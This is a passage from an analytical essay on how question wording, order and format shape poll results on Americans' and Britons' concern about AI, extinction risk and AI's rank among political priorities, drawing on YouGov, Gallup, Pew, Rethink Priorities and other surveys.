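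YouGov's 46% came from two polls. In the first, YouGov asked 20,810 adults whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then asked about a six-month pause in AI development, quoting a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The question on extinction came last. Critics on social media and in the press objected that the first two questions would alarm people.

YouGov then redesigned the questionnaire and polled 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. The new version first asked how likely humanity was to end within various periods, and it listed AI as one of nine possible causes. It also let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, and moved the question on the pause to after the one on extinction. Although 10% chose "impossible", the share who were concerned was again 46%.

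That is reassuring, but the comparison was not randomised. YouGov made several changes at once, and some of their effects could have cancelled out. Dropping the "profound risks" quotation should have lowered concern, while opening with the end of humanity may have raised it. With a sample of 1,000, YouGov could also have missed a true change of about 3 points.

The second poll did contain a proper experiment, on the pause. YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings:

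- The simple version asked for people's view of a half-year pause on certain kinds of AI development and gave no arguments. It found 57% in support and 22% opposed.
- The original version first mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, and gave their reasons. It found 61% in support and 19% opposed.
- The balanced version also cited critics who thought that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. It found 60% in support and 20% opposed.

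YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the experiment was too small to show that. Each version went to about 333 people. For two groups of *n* people, both with a true share of *p*, chance alone will produce a difference of up to

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

in 95 cases out of 100. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 333, that is 1.96 × √(0.48/333) ≈ 0.074, or about 7 points. The 4-point gap between the simple and original versions is therefore compatible with no effect, and also with a true effect of 11 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 4-point effect, YouGov would have needed about 2,350 people per wording.

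The original wording drew 69% support in YouGov's first poll and 61% in the second, a gap too large to be chance. The first poll came soon after the technology leaders published their letter, and in the second, the question followed a series of questions about human extinction. So timing and question order may have mattered more than whether the question included arguments.

Rethink Priorities found lower support, with 51% in favor and 25% opposed. Its question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities attributes the difference to this more neutral wording, although its sample and answer options also differed from YouGov's. In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

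Swapping one term for another in a survey question can make little difference to the results. GovAI randomly varied whether 2,000 Americans read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management, and agreement was the same, within sampling error. But terms do change what people picture. When GovAI asked which of ten applications, such as Google Search or industrial robots, use a given technology, the answers for nine of them depended on whether it called the technology AI, automation, machine learning or robotics.

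### Why naming a danger raises concern

In its second poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about several of the specific causes: 66% about nuclear weapons, 66% about a world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. The general figure should be at least as high as any of these, because anyone worried that a nuclear war will kill everyone has reason to worry about the end of the human race.

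YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed story more likely than a broader one that includes it. Zaller's account also fits, since "nuclear weapons" brings far more to mind than "the end of the human race". Chance could explain the 3-point gap for AI but not the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons.

Mentioning AI in a question can raise concern about job loss. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people, reported in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", 56% were concerned, even though losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing one for any reason.

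Some people will express concern about almost anything a pollster mentions. A quarter of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes listed. The alien figure is a useful baseline, and the figure for AI is 21 points higher. But it would be wrong to subtract one from the other, because some of the people concerned about aliens may be sincere.

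The general question also helps to explain a difference by age. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 62% and 29%. Much of the age gap over AI therefore reflected a broader difference in concern about extinction.

### One sentence in many surveys

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI scientists and company heads. The signers called for making it a "global priority" to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", and compared that risk with "pandemics and nuclear war". Researchers have since asked very different groups of people about the statement, so their results show how much answers can vary when the wording stays nearly the same.

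Within days, Rethink Priorities put it to respondents from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates regulation, commissioned YouGov to put it to voters that July and published the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, used it in nine countries, including the United States, for its *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*.

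*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reported what students at one elite university thought of generative AI. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) described a national survey in Australia. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reported the views of people at a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote.

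| Survey | Respondents | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 American adults | 59 |
| AIPI, July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | 70 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, October 2023 | About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | 40 (Germany) to 56 (South Korea) |
| Noetel and colleagues, early 2024 | 1,141 Australian adults | 80 |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues, April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40 |
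| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a public talk | 93 before, 96 after |

The 11-point gap between the first two surveys is much larger than chance would produce, but a difference in the answer options, rather than growing alarm over the summer, could account for all of it. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% chose a neutral answer. If we leave out everyone who took no side, agreement is 59/(59 + 26), or 69%. AIPI's announcement doesn't list the options that voters saw. If they had no neutral option, and if neutral people split in the same proportions as everyone else, as we would expect from Schuman and Presser, the two surveys found about the same level of agreement.

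AIPI also says in its announcement that its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion", and it promises to advocate a cautious approach to AI. That doesn't make the 70% figure false, but AIPI chose the questions around it. The announcement is also careless in places, giving the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one line and 86% in another.

In the nine-country survey, no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 31% in every country took neither side. In Germany, at least 47% did. Germans look less convinced than Americans if we compare the shares who agreed (40% and 59%), but more convinced if we compare the ratios of agreement to disagreement (at least three to one and a little over two to one). The survey's published summary quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". If respondents saw that version, they were answering about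 extinction in general.

Harvard students could choose a neutral answer too, so their 40% is not directly comparable with the 70%, although Kestin and Soares compare them. The student survey also doesn't support the claim that concern about AI is limited to an elite. Computer science students were over-represented among respondents, and students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree, so a representative sample might have shown even less agreement. However, the survey was small and covered only one campus, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

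Kestin and Soares's audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, which is enough to explain their much higher figure, though they suggest it is consistent with concern rising as AI improved. Noetel and colleagues describe their 80% figure for Australia as support for preventing "catastrophic risks", but elsewhere they describe the same result as about extinction. Readers of the milder phrase could easily misunderstand what Australians had agreed to.

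Rethink Priorities also tested the answer format by asking each person, in random order, whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. Support was 58%, almost the same as agreement, but only 22% opposed the statement, compared with 26% who disagreed with it, and more people were neutral on the support question. This doesn't test whether people simply tend to agree, because both questions presented the same claim in the same direction. Testing that would require showing some respondents a statement that AI should *not* be a global priority, as in the crime experiment.

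#### Why people disagree

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Of the 31% who disagreed, 36% said that other problems matter more, which was the most common reason. Many mentioned climate change. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Among younger people who disagreed, 43% gave this reason, compared with 28% of older ones.

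Another 23% of those who disagreed did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought AI would stay under human control, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Agreeing with the CAIS statement means accepting that AI might cause extinction, that reducing the risk deserves a global effort, and that the risk belongs in the same class as nuclear war. A person who accepts the first two claims but rejects the third will disagree with the statement despite being worried about AI. Rethink Priorities accordingly suggested that some people who disagreed might still support action to reduce the risk. It also warned that people who agree may not support specific policies that would make AI as high a priority as pandemics.

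### Asking people to name the danger themselves

Pollsters can avoid suggesting a danger by letting people name one. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has asked Americans on Prolific to list, from most to least probable, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they name AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology".

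The share who named AI has more than tripled. The ranges below are calculated with the formula for a simple random sample, assuming 300 respondents in each survey.

| Survey | Named AI (%) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7 | 4–10 |
| April 2023 | 12 | 8–16 |
| April 2024 | 15 | 11–19 |
| Latest | 24 | 19–29 |

The rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the rise from 15% to 24% and the rise over the whole period almost certainly aren't. These ranges account only for random sampling error. People who take paid surveys online may hear more about AI than others do, so the true share among all Americans could be well outside these ranges.

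The Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously, and some contradict themselves. It doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself but is more confident about the trend. It also found that many people who named AI, and some who did not, support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause.

Readers objected that the method counts people as unaware if they know the arguments about AI but think three other dangers are more likely. The Observatory agreed that this could happen but doubted that it had a significant impact. The opposite error also seems possible, because the question requires three answers and a person who thinks extinction nearly impossible may write "AI" just to fill the last space.

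The figure was lower in Britain. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults there a very similar question, and 9% named AI after weighting, with a margin of error of at least 1.5 points. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Asteroids and other cosmic events (25%) also ranked above AI.

A YouGov poll in Britain the year before let people pick up to three causes from a list, and about 17% picked AI. Respondents chose about two causes each, while almost everyone who wrote their own answers gave three, so each danger should have scored higher in the written version. Climate change did, at 58% against 38%, but AI scored lower.

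Rethink Priorities suggested two reasons why people might not name AI as a risk unless they see it on a list. They may not think of it until they see it there and find it plausible, or they may think of it but fear looking silly. Its April 2023 survey of Americans offers a little evidence on embarrassment. It asked people what percentage of others believed that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, on the theory that people report others' views more freely than their own. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. The gap could mean that a few people were hiding their views, or just that people were bad at guessing.

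The Harvard survey shows the difference between prompted and unprompted answers within one group. About 40% of the students agreed with the CAIS statement. When asked in the same survey to write down their biggest concerns about generative AI, 134 gave answers that the researchers could categorize. Only 9 of those answers mentioned extinction, while 44 mentioned job loss.

### Two opposite results from Blue Rose

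Blue Rose Research published two conflicting results on a single slide, which attributes both to a survey of 8,559 people in January 2026. When asked how they felt about the "long-term impact of Artificial Intelligence on society as a whole", 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. When asked whether they were generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic. The sample is too large for chance to explain the gap.

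The answers to the first question add up to only 86%, so the slide probably leaves out a middle option that 14% chose. More people took a side on the second question, but that alone doesn't explain the reversal. A middle option usually doesn't change the balance between the two sides, yet the share of optimists among people who took a side was 32% on the first question and 52% on the second.

I think the two questions probably got different results because "development" makes people think of better technology, while "impact on society" makes them think of lost jobs and misuse. A less likely explanation is that undecided people lean hopeful when pressed. Only an experiment that changed one feature of the questions at a time could separate these explanations.

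The slides don't support ITIF's charge that Blue Rose buried the 44–41 result and led with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, under the heading that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the summary at the front. ITIF was itself selective, because it took the 44–41 split as the public's actual view and did not mention the 18–39 split beside it.

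ITIF's complaint about the choice between workers and companies is stronger. In that question, 58% preferred help for workers who lose jobs to AI, 20% preferred incentives for technology companies and 22% were not sure. The question paired the first option with lower company profits and the second with lost jobs, which is not an even trade. But ITIF's quotation left out the best argument for the companies' side, "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world in developing AI", so the full question is less lopsided than the version ITIF criticised.

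ITIF also argued that Blue Rose primed people with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" before asking about AI. According to the slides, Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in a December 2025 survey and about AI in separate surveys in January and March 2026. Unless Blue Rose repeated the economy question, nobody answered it just before the AI questions. That question also let people answer that things are mostly fair, which 26% chose, while 64% chose "rigged". The line about new technology stacking the deck is Blue Rose's commentary for its readers.

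ITIF also objected, with more justification, that the report merges anger about the cost of living with worry about AI. Blue Rose says voters see "one unified threat", but its slides show no question about whether people connect the two. In the closest one, 72% were concerned that AI would drive down wages.

ITIF's last criticism was of a sample video script, which claims that AI will probably eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The slides give no source for that number, and ITIF is right to object to it. However, the script comes from tests of which videos raise support for Democrats, and nothing suggests that people saw it before answering the opinion questions. The script is a good reason to distrust Blue Rose's choice of what to emphasise, but a weaker reason to distrust its survey percentages.

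### What happens when people read about extinction

A survey question that mentions a danger gives people a few words about it, while a newspaper story gives them far more. Some critics of the focus on extinction worry that such stories make people less concerned about harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people on Prolific between February and June 2024. Most were Americans, and 1,500 were British. Some people read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

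The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly as if one person in four had moved up one point. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points.

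The main evidence that catastrophic headlines distract people from present harms comes from the second experiment, in which people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after correction for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

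The experiments surveyed people right after they read the material and let them rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas attention, money and legislative time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that the findings are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from other risks, but leave open whether it affects funding and what regulators focus on.

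Describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a system "thinks" or "decides", might make the danger more vivid. To test this, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles, with or without such language. Another group of 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic risks. In total, 815 people, recruited between January and May 2026, passed a reading test and answered questions before and after reading.

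Describing AI in human terms made almost no difference to readers' views. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the articles on chatbots with those on recommendation systems, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe did change some views. Their readers rated AI's impact on society less positively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and had less faith in safety testing (a factor of 37).

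The second change is less certain than the factor indicates. People answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the drop may come from the difference in questions. The question about society's overall direction was the same both times, so that result doesn't have this problem. The evidence was inconclusive for the question about humans losing control of AI, the main subject of many such warnings.

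## Where AI ranks when people name the most important problems

Those experiments all measured people's reactions after researchers brought up AI. Questions about priorities are a harder test, because people have to think of AI themselves or choose it over concerns like rent and grocery bills. Pollsters' methods of asking about priorities differ mainly in how much help they give respondents. AI has ranked low with every method so far, although the share of people who name or choose it ranges from under 0.5% to 35%.

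### Open questions

Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem since the 1930s. Interviewers now telephone a random sample of adults (1,200 in July 2026) and ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup then sorts the answers into more than 40 categories (Gallup, 2026). Some people name more than one problem, so the July figures add up to 133%.

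Gallup's running table has no category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", shown here with two others, in percentages.

| 2026 | Computers/technology | Unemployment/jobs | War in the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | under 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| February | under 0.5 | 2 | under 0.5 |
| March | under 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| April | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| May | under 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| June | under 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
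| July | under 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| August | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| September | 1 | 1 | 7 |

In an earlier release from Gallup (2026), the share naming technology was also under 0.5% in November 2025 and 1% in December.

These are tiny numbers of people. In a sample of 1,000, 1% is ten people. The usual margin-of-error formula works badly for shares this small, because it assumes that the sample is as likely to be too high as too low by the same amount. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works better:

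(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. For ten people in 1,000, the range is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The real range is wider because Gallup weights its responses. Its published margin of 4 points for 1,200 people matches that of a simple random sample of about 600. For a 1% share in a sample of 600, the range is about 0.5% to 2.2%.

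In July, the technology category contained about three of the 1,200 respondents after weighting. Rounding also exaggerates small changes, because Gallup prints 0.4% as an asterisk and 0.5% as 1%. The rise from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August may be real, but there is reason for caution because the figure was also 1% in April and fell back the next month.

#### Where an answer about AI gets filed

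A coder could reasonably file the answer "AI is going to take everybody's jobs" under either technology or unemployment. If most such answers went to unemployment, the technology category would understate how many people named AI.

Based on the table, even if everyone in the jobs category had been talking about AI, adding them to the technology category would have brought the total to about 2% in September and not much more than 3% in any month of 2026. Some of them must have been talking about ordinary unemployment, so the true figure is lower.

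Worries about AI could also end up in other categories. Someone who fears what automation will do to wages may say only "the economy", an answer 11% gave in September. Someone who dislikes data centres might name the environment or fuel prices. Conversely, the technology category presumably includes some people who were thinking of smartphones or social media. Gallup could settle much of this by searching the recorded answers for "AI" and "artificial intelligence".

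Answers to the question can change quickly when a new problem appears. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April, once the United States was at war with Iran. But people name some subjects that Americans constantly argue about no more often than technology. In September, 1% named abortion, 1% named crime and under 0.5% named guns. So a share of 1% doesn't mean that only 1% of the public has strong feelings about a subject.

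#### Campaign topics and longer answers

In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked half of its panel a different open question, about the one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district talk about. Of the 1,793 adults who answered, 2%, or roughly 36 people, named technology or AI (*American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey*, 2026). Crime and social issues also got 2% each, while education and the environment got 1% each. Economic issues came first with 27%, including 14% for the cost of living, wages and affordability.

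The main report on the survey, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), does not show AI in its chart for this question. The chart covers only registered voters and includes only answers that at least 4% of them gave. AI appears further down in the full results.

Of Pew's respondents, 27% were not sure or gave no answer. Among the rest, who named an issue or said "none", nearly 3% named technology or AI. Pew's question is also slightly more likely than Gallup's to draw AI as an answer, since a person might want to hear candidates explain their plans for AI without thinking it the country's worst problem.

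Some pollsters let people name more problems. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 survey on what the public wanted government to work on in the coming year, allowed up to five answers. In that survey, 14% named unemployment and jobs, compared with 2% in Gallup's January survey. The two questions differ in other ways, but much of the gap must come from the extra answers, because a problem that people would list fourth usually goes unrecorded when most of them give only one. AI could be one of these lower-ranked problems for many people.

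#### Open questions outside the United States

People in most countries name different problems from Americans. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey that asked about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem between March and October 2025. Worldwide, the economy came first. Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries, and only Taiwan had a significantly higher share naming it than the United States. In Gallup's American series, 30% named the government or poor leadership in September 2026, nearly as many as named all economic problems together. AI therefore competes for Americans' answers with a concern that few other countries rank first, and the share of Americans naming AI should not be read as a world figure.

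Ipsos, a polling company, has run a comparable series in Britain, the Issues Index, since the 1970s. Interviewers ask roughly 1,000 adults to name the most important issue facing Britain, then any other important issues, without showing them a list. Ipsos combines the answers to both questions. The follow-up question gives people more chance to name smaller issues than Gallup's question does. The share naming an issue can rise sharply. Only a small minority of Britons named Europe in 2010, but around seven in ten did in 2019, at the height of the argument over Brexit.

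### Lists, with AI and without it

Pew asked the other half of its panel, 1,761 adults, the same question about campaign topics but gave them five issues to choose from, none of them AI, and a space to write in another. Comparing the halves shows how a list affects people's answers.

| Issue | Own words (%) | Chosen from the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27 | 47 |
| Healthcare | 4 | 19 |
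| Immigration | 7 | 14 |
| Foreign policy | 4 | 5 |
| Education | 1 | 5 |
| Technology/AI | 2 | not on the list |
| Government ethics or Trump | 11 | 3 (written in) |
| Not sure or no answer | 27 | 2 |

Some of the increase came from people who had no answer of their own and took one from the list. But among people who gave an answer, healthcare still rises from about 5% to 19%, so the list must also have reminded many people of an issue they would not have thought of or would have put second.

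Issues missing from Pew's list got less support than when Pew offered no list. Government ethics and Trump together fell from 11% to 3%, although anyone could have written them in. AI also fell, since the written answers had no category for it and at most a few people in the 3% that Pew labels "something else" could have named it.

Most pollsters left AI out of their regular issue polls until recently. Echelon Insights, a Republican-founded polling firm, asks voters every month what the biggest issue facing the country is. Its *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) lists 15 options, and AI is not among them. The *March 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) also lists 15 options. The *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) lists 16, including AI, which 1% of voters chose first.

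In July, the news outlet Puck published a poll of 1,004 likely voters that used the same question, also with 16 options. In its *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% chose AI as the biggest issue, compared with 29% for the cost of living and 17% for political corruption.

Navigator Research, which polls for progressive groups, added AI to its list of issues at about the same time. Its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. Three of the other options added in the same survey drew more people, with 6% choosing reining in government overreach, 5% the integrity of elections and 2% the conflict with Iran.

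The weekly poll by The Economist and YouGov also uses a fixed list, which in 2025 had 15 issues and no option for AI, so that year's results can't show how many Americans would have chosen it. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has led the list for four years.

Listing AI as an option does not seem to make more people choose it as their top issue. It was the first choice of 1% to 2% in the three polls that offered it, about the same as in Gallup's and Pew's open questions. So forgetfulness is probably not the main reason that AI ranks low. Most voters who see AI on a list still choose other issues, such as the cost of living. By contrast, when pollsters in Britain asked about causes of human extinction, more people picked AI from a list than wrote it down unprompted.

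### Choosing two issues

Because each person has only one first choice, Echelon and Puck also ask for a second. In both June and July, 4% of voters put AI in their top two. In July, that tied AI with taxes for tenth place out of 16, behind crime (8%) and the environment (6%) and ahead of race relations (3%) and abortion (2%).

In the same July poll, 39% of voters thought that AI would do humanity more harm than good, nearly ten times the share who put AI in their top two.

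Part of the explanation may be that voters haven't yet connected AI with party politics. When Puck's pollsters asked about Donald Trump's handling of AI, 22% of voters were unsure, compared with 3% for the economy, immigration and foreign policy. Daniller and colleagues asked adults which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% agreed with neither, and that figure didn't exceed 33% on any other subject. Voters asked to name the country's biggest issues during an election year have little reason to think of a subject the parties aren't visibly fighting over.

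#### The people who expect extinction

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters shows most clearly how belief and priority are related, because it asked the same people about both. Jain reported the totals for each answer and the 25% of voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. These figures are enough to complete the table, which gives percentages of all voters.

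| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Did not | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Only about 2% of voters, or some 60 people, both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two (the top left cell). About 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 1.6% of all voters (6% of 27%) to be in the top left cell, which also rounds to 2%.

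Because of rounding, the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%, so between 4% and 11% of the people who thought extinction likely may have prioritised AI. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone appears to have made voters at most slightly more likely to call it a top issue.

The title of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which is too strong. The poll let each person choose only two issues, and AI might have come third. Some who called extinction likely may have been thinking of a distant century. Others may believe it is likely but think no politician can do anything about it. Still, it is hard to see how someone could firmly believe that extinction is likely within their lifetime and rank two other issues above it. Many of the 27% were probably giving the kind of answer that Converse and Zaller described.

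Jain compares the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Ending *Roe* was already unpopular, he argues, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis for AI too. There is a hint of how this might work in the same poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's team identifies as the two already most exposed to AI.

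### Best-worst scaling

When respondents choose two issues out of 16, we still learn little about how they rank the other 14. People can't reliably put dozens of issues in order, so pollsters who want a full ranking can use best-worst scaling, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Respondents see four or five issues at a time, pick the most and least important, and then get another set.

When someone picks the most and least important of four issues, we learn how they rank five of the six possible pairs. For example, if they pick the cost of living as most important and gun rights as least, they rank the cost of living above the other three issues, and the middle two above gun rights. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown.

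To turn the picks into a ranking, analysts assume that every issue has a strength, *v*, and that people choose issues in proportion to it. The chance of choosing issue *i* as the most important in a set is

*v*ᵢ / (sum of *v* for all issues in the set)

and the chance of choosing it as the least important is

(1/*v*ᵢ) / (sum of 1/*v* for all issues in the set)

Here is a set of four with invented strengths. The strengths add up to 15 and their inverses add up to 1.875.

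| Issue | Strength | Picked as most important (%) | Picked as least important (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 8 | 53 | 7 |
| Healthcare | 4 | 27 | 13 |
| AI | 2 | 13 | 27 |
| Gun rights | 1 | 7 | 53 |

The analyst sees only people's picks, so a computer searches for the issue strengths that make those picks most likely. The 39 issues form 741 pairs, and a person who works through 12 sets of four settles only about 60 of them, so the ranking pools many people's answers.

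Best-worst scaling favors AI as much as a list can, because people see it named and compare it with only a few other issues instead of searching through 16. The method also prevents people from calling everything important. But people who don't care about any of the issues shown still have to choose, so the results include non-attitudes here too.

#### Blue Rose's ranking

Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, and found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The slide with this result doesn't give the method, the sample, the date, the names of the other issues or the size of the rise. The ranking almost certainly came from something like best-worst scaling, because people can't sort a list of 39 issues, but that is an inference.

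An issue can rise quickly and still rank low. If AI's strength in the example had been 0.5 a year earlier and the others had been the same, AI would have been the most important issue for 4% of people (0.5 out of 13.5), compared with 13% now. Yet AI is still well behind healthcare. An issue near the bottom can multiply its strength several times before it gets close to the issues at the top, whereas the cost of living has little room to rise.

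The example also shows that the scores are relative. The cost of living would have dropped from 59% to 53% even though nobody had become less worried about it. If Americans had grown more anxious about all 39 issues equally, Blue Rose's scores would not have changed.

If the list was the same in both years, AI can have climbed at most ten places to reach 29th, because it cannot have started below 39th. Even a small gain in its score may have moved it up several places, since issues that hardly anyone picks tend to have similar scores.

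AI's rank depends on how the pollster divides up the list. If Blue Rose listed inflation, housing, wages, jobs and taxes separately, AI would have five economic issues above it, while a pollster that combined them would have one. In Puck's poll, which used 16 broader issues, AI tied for tenth. Both polls put AI below the middle of the list, and I would not read more than that into the difference between their rankings.

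### Rating issues one at a time

Pollsters can also ask how important each issue on a list is, letting people call as many important as they like. AI scores far higher on these questions than when people are asked to name the most important problems.

AP-NORC interviewed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026, shortly before the November midterm elections, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran.

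These five shares add up to 337%, so the average person put more than three of the five issues in the top group. That makes 35% much less impressive than it sounds. It is close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac in September that they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival. In both cases the pollster brought up AI, and respondents could express alarm about it without choosing it over other issues.

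Other pollsters also found that voters rate several issues as highly important. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters rated the economy very important to their vote, and that clear majorities in both parties said the same about the future of democracy. In Gallup's October ratings, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came out on top, and Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Unlike a ranking, these ratings let a person call many issues very important, and let one group give higher ratings overall than another.

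Gallup also asked about the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters rated it extremely important to their vote. A month earlier, 1% of adults had named computers or technology as the country's top problem in Gallup's open question. The two questions cover slightly different subjects and populations, but the gap is mostly due to asking people to rate a listed issue in one case and to name a problem themselves in the other.

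The next table compares three subjects across four kinds of question. The first column shows all economic answers combined for Gallup and Pew, the cost of living for Puck, and the economy for AP-NORC.

| Question | Economy (%) | Healthcare (%) | AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, own words, September | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Pew Research Center, own words, July | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Puck, top two of 16, July | 45 | 13 | 4 |
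| AP-NORC, rated one at a time, October | 85 | 69 | 35 |

In every row, AI ranks below healthcare and healthcare ranks below the economy, but the gaps vary widely. The economy's share is about 31 times AI's in Gallup's question and less than two and a half times AI's in AP-NORC's. Every method therefore supports the claim that AI is a low priority compared with household costs, but the percentage of Americans who treat AI as a priority means little without the question they were asked.

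Gallup found that only 3% of Americans named healthcare as the most important problem, yet it ranked among the leading issues when voters rated them. A low percentage in the first row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care about the issue.

### Important, or just a problem

Political scientists have used answers to the most important problem question to measure salience for decades. Christopher Wlezien objected in *On the salience of political issues* (2005) that the question mixes up whether an issue is important to people and whether it is currently a problem. Someone might regard national defence as the most important thing a government does but never mention it because the country seems safe.

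Gallup's records show how large this effect can be. In February 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, 69% of Americans rated economic conditions as poor, and 86% named an economic problem as the country's most important. In January 2020, 62% rated conditions as excellent or good, and only 10% named an economic problem. Americans presumably still cared about the economy in 2020, but most no longer thought something was wrong with it.

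Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country *today*, but many of the harms that people fear from AI are still to come. A person who expects AI to cause mass unemployment in ten years, or extinction in thirty, could leave it out because they took the question literally. In Rethink Priorities' survey, about a fifth of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement said this was because AI was not a threat yet.

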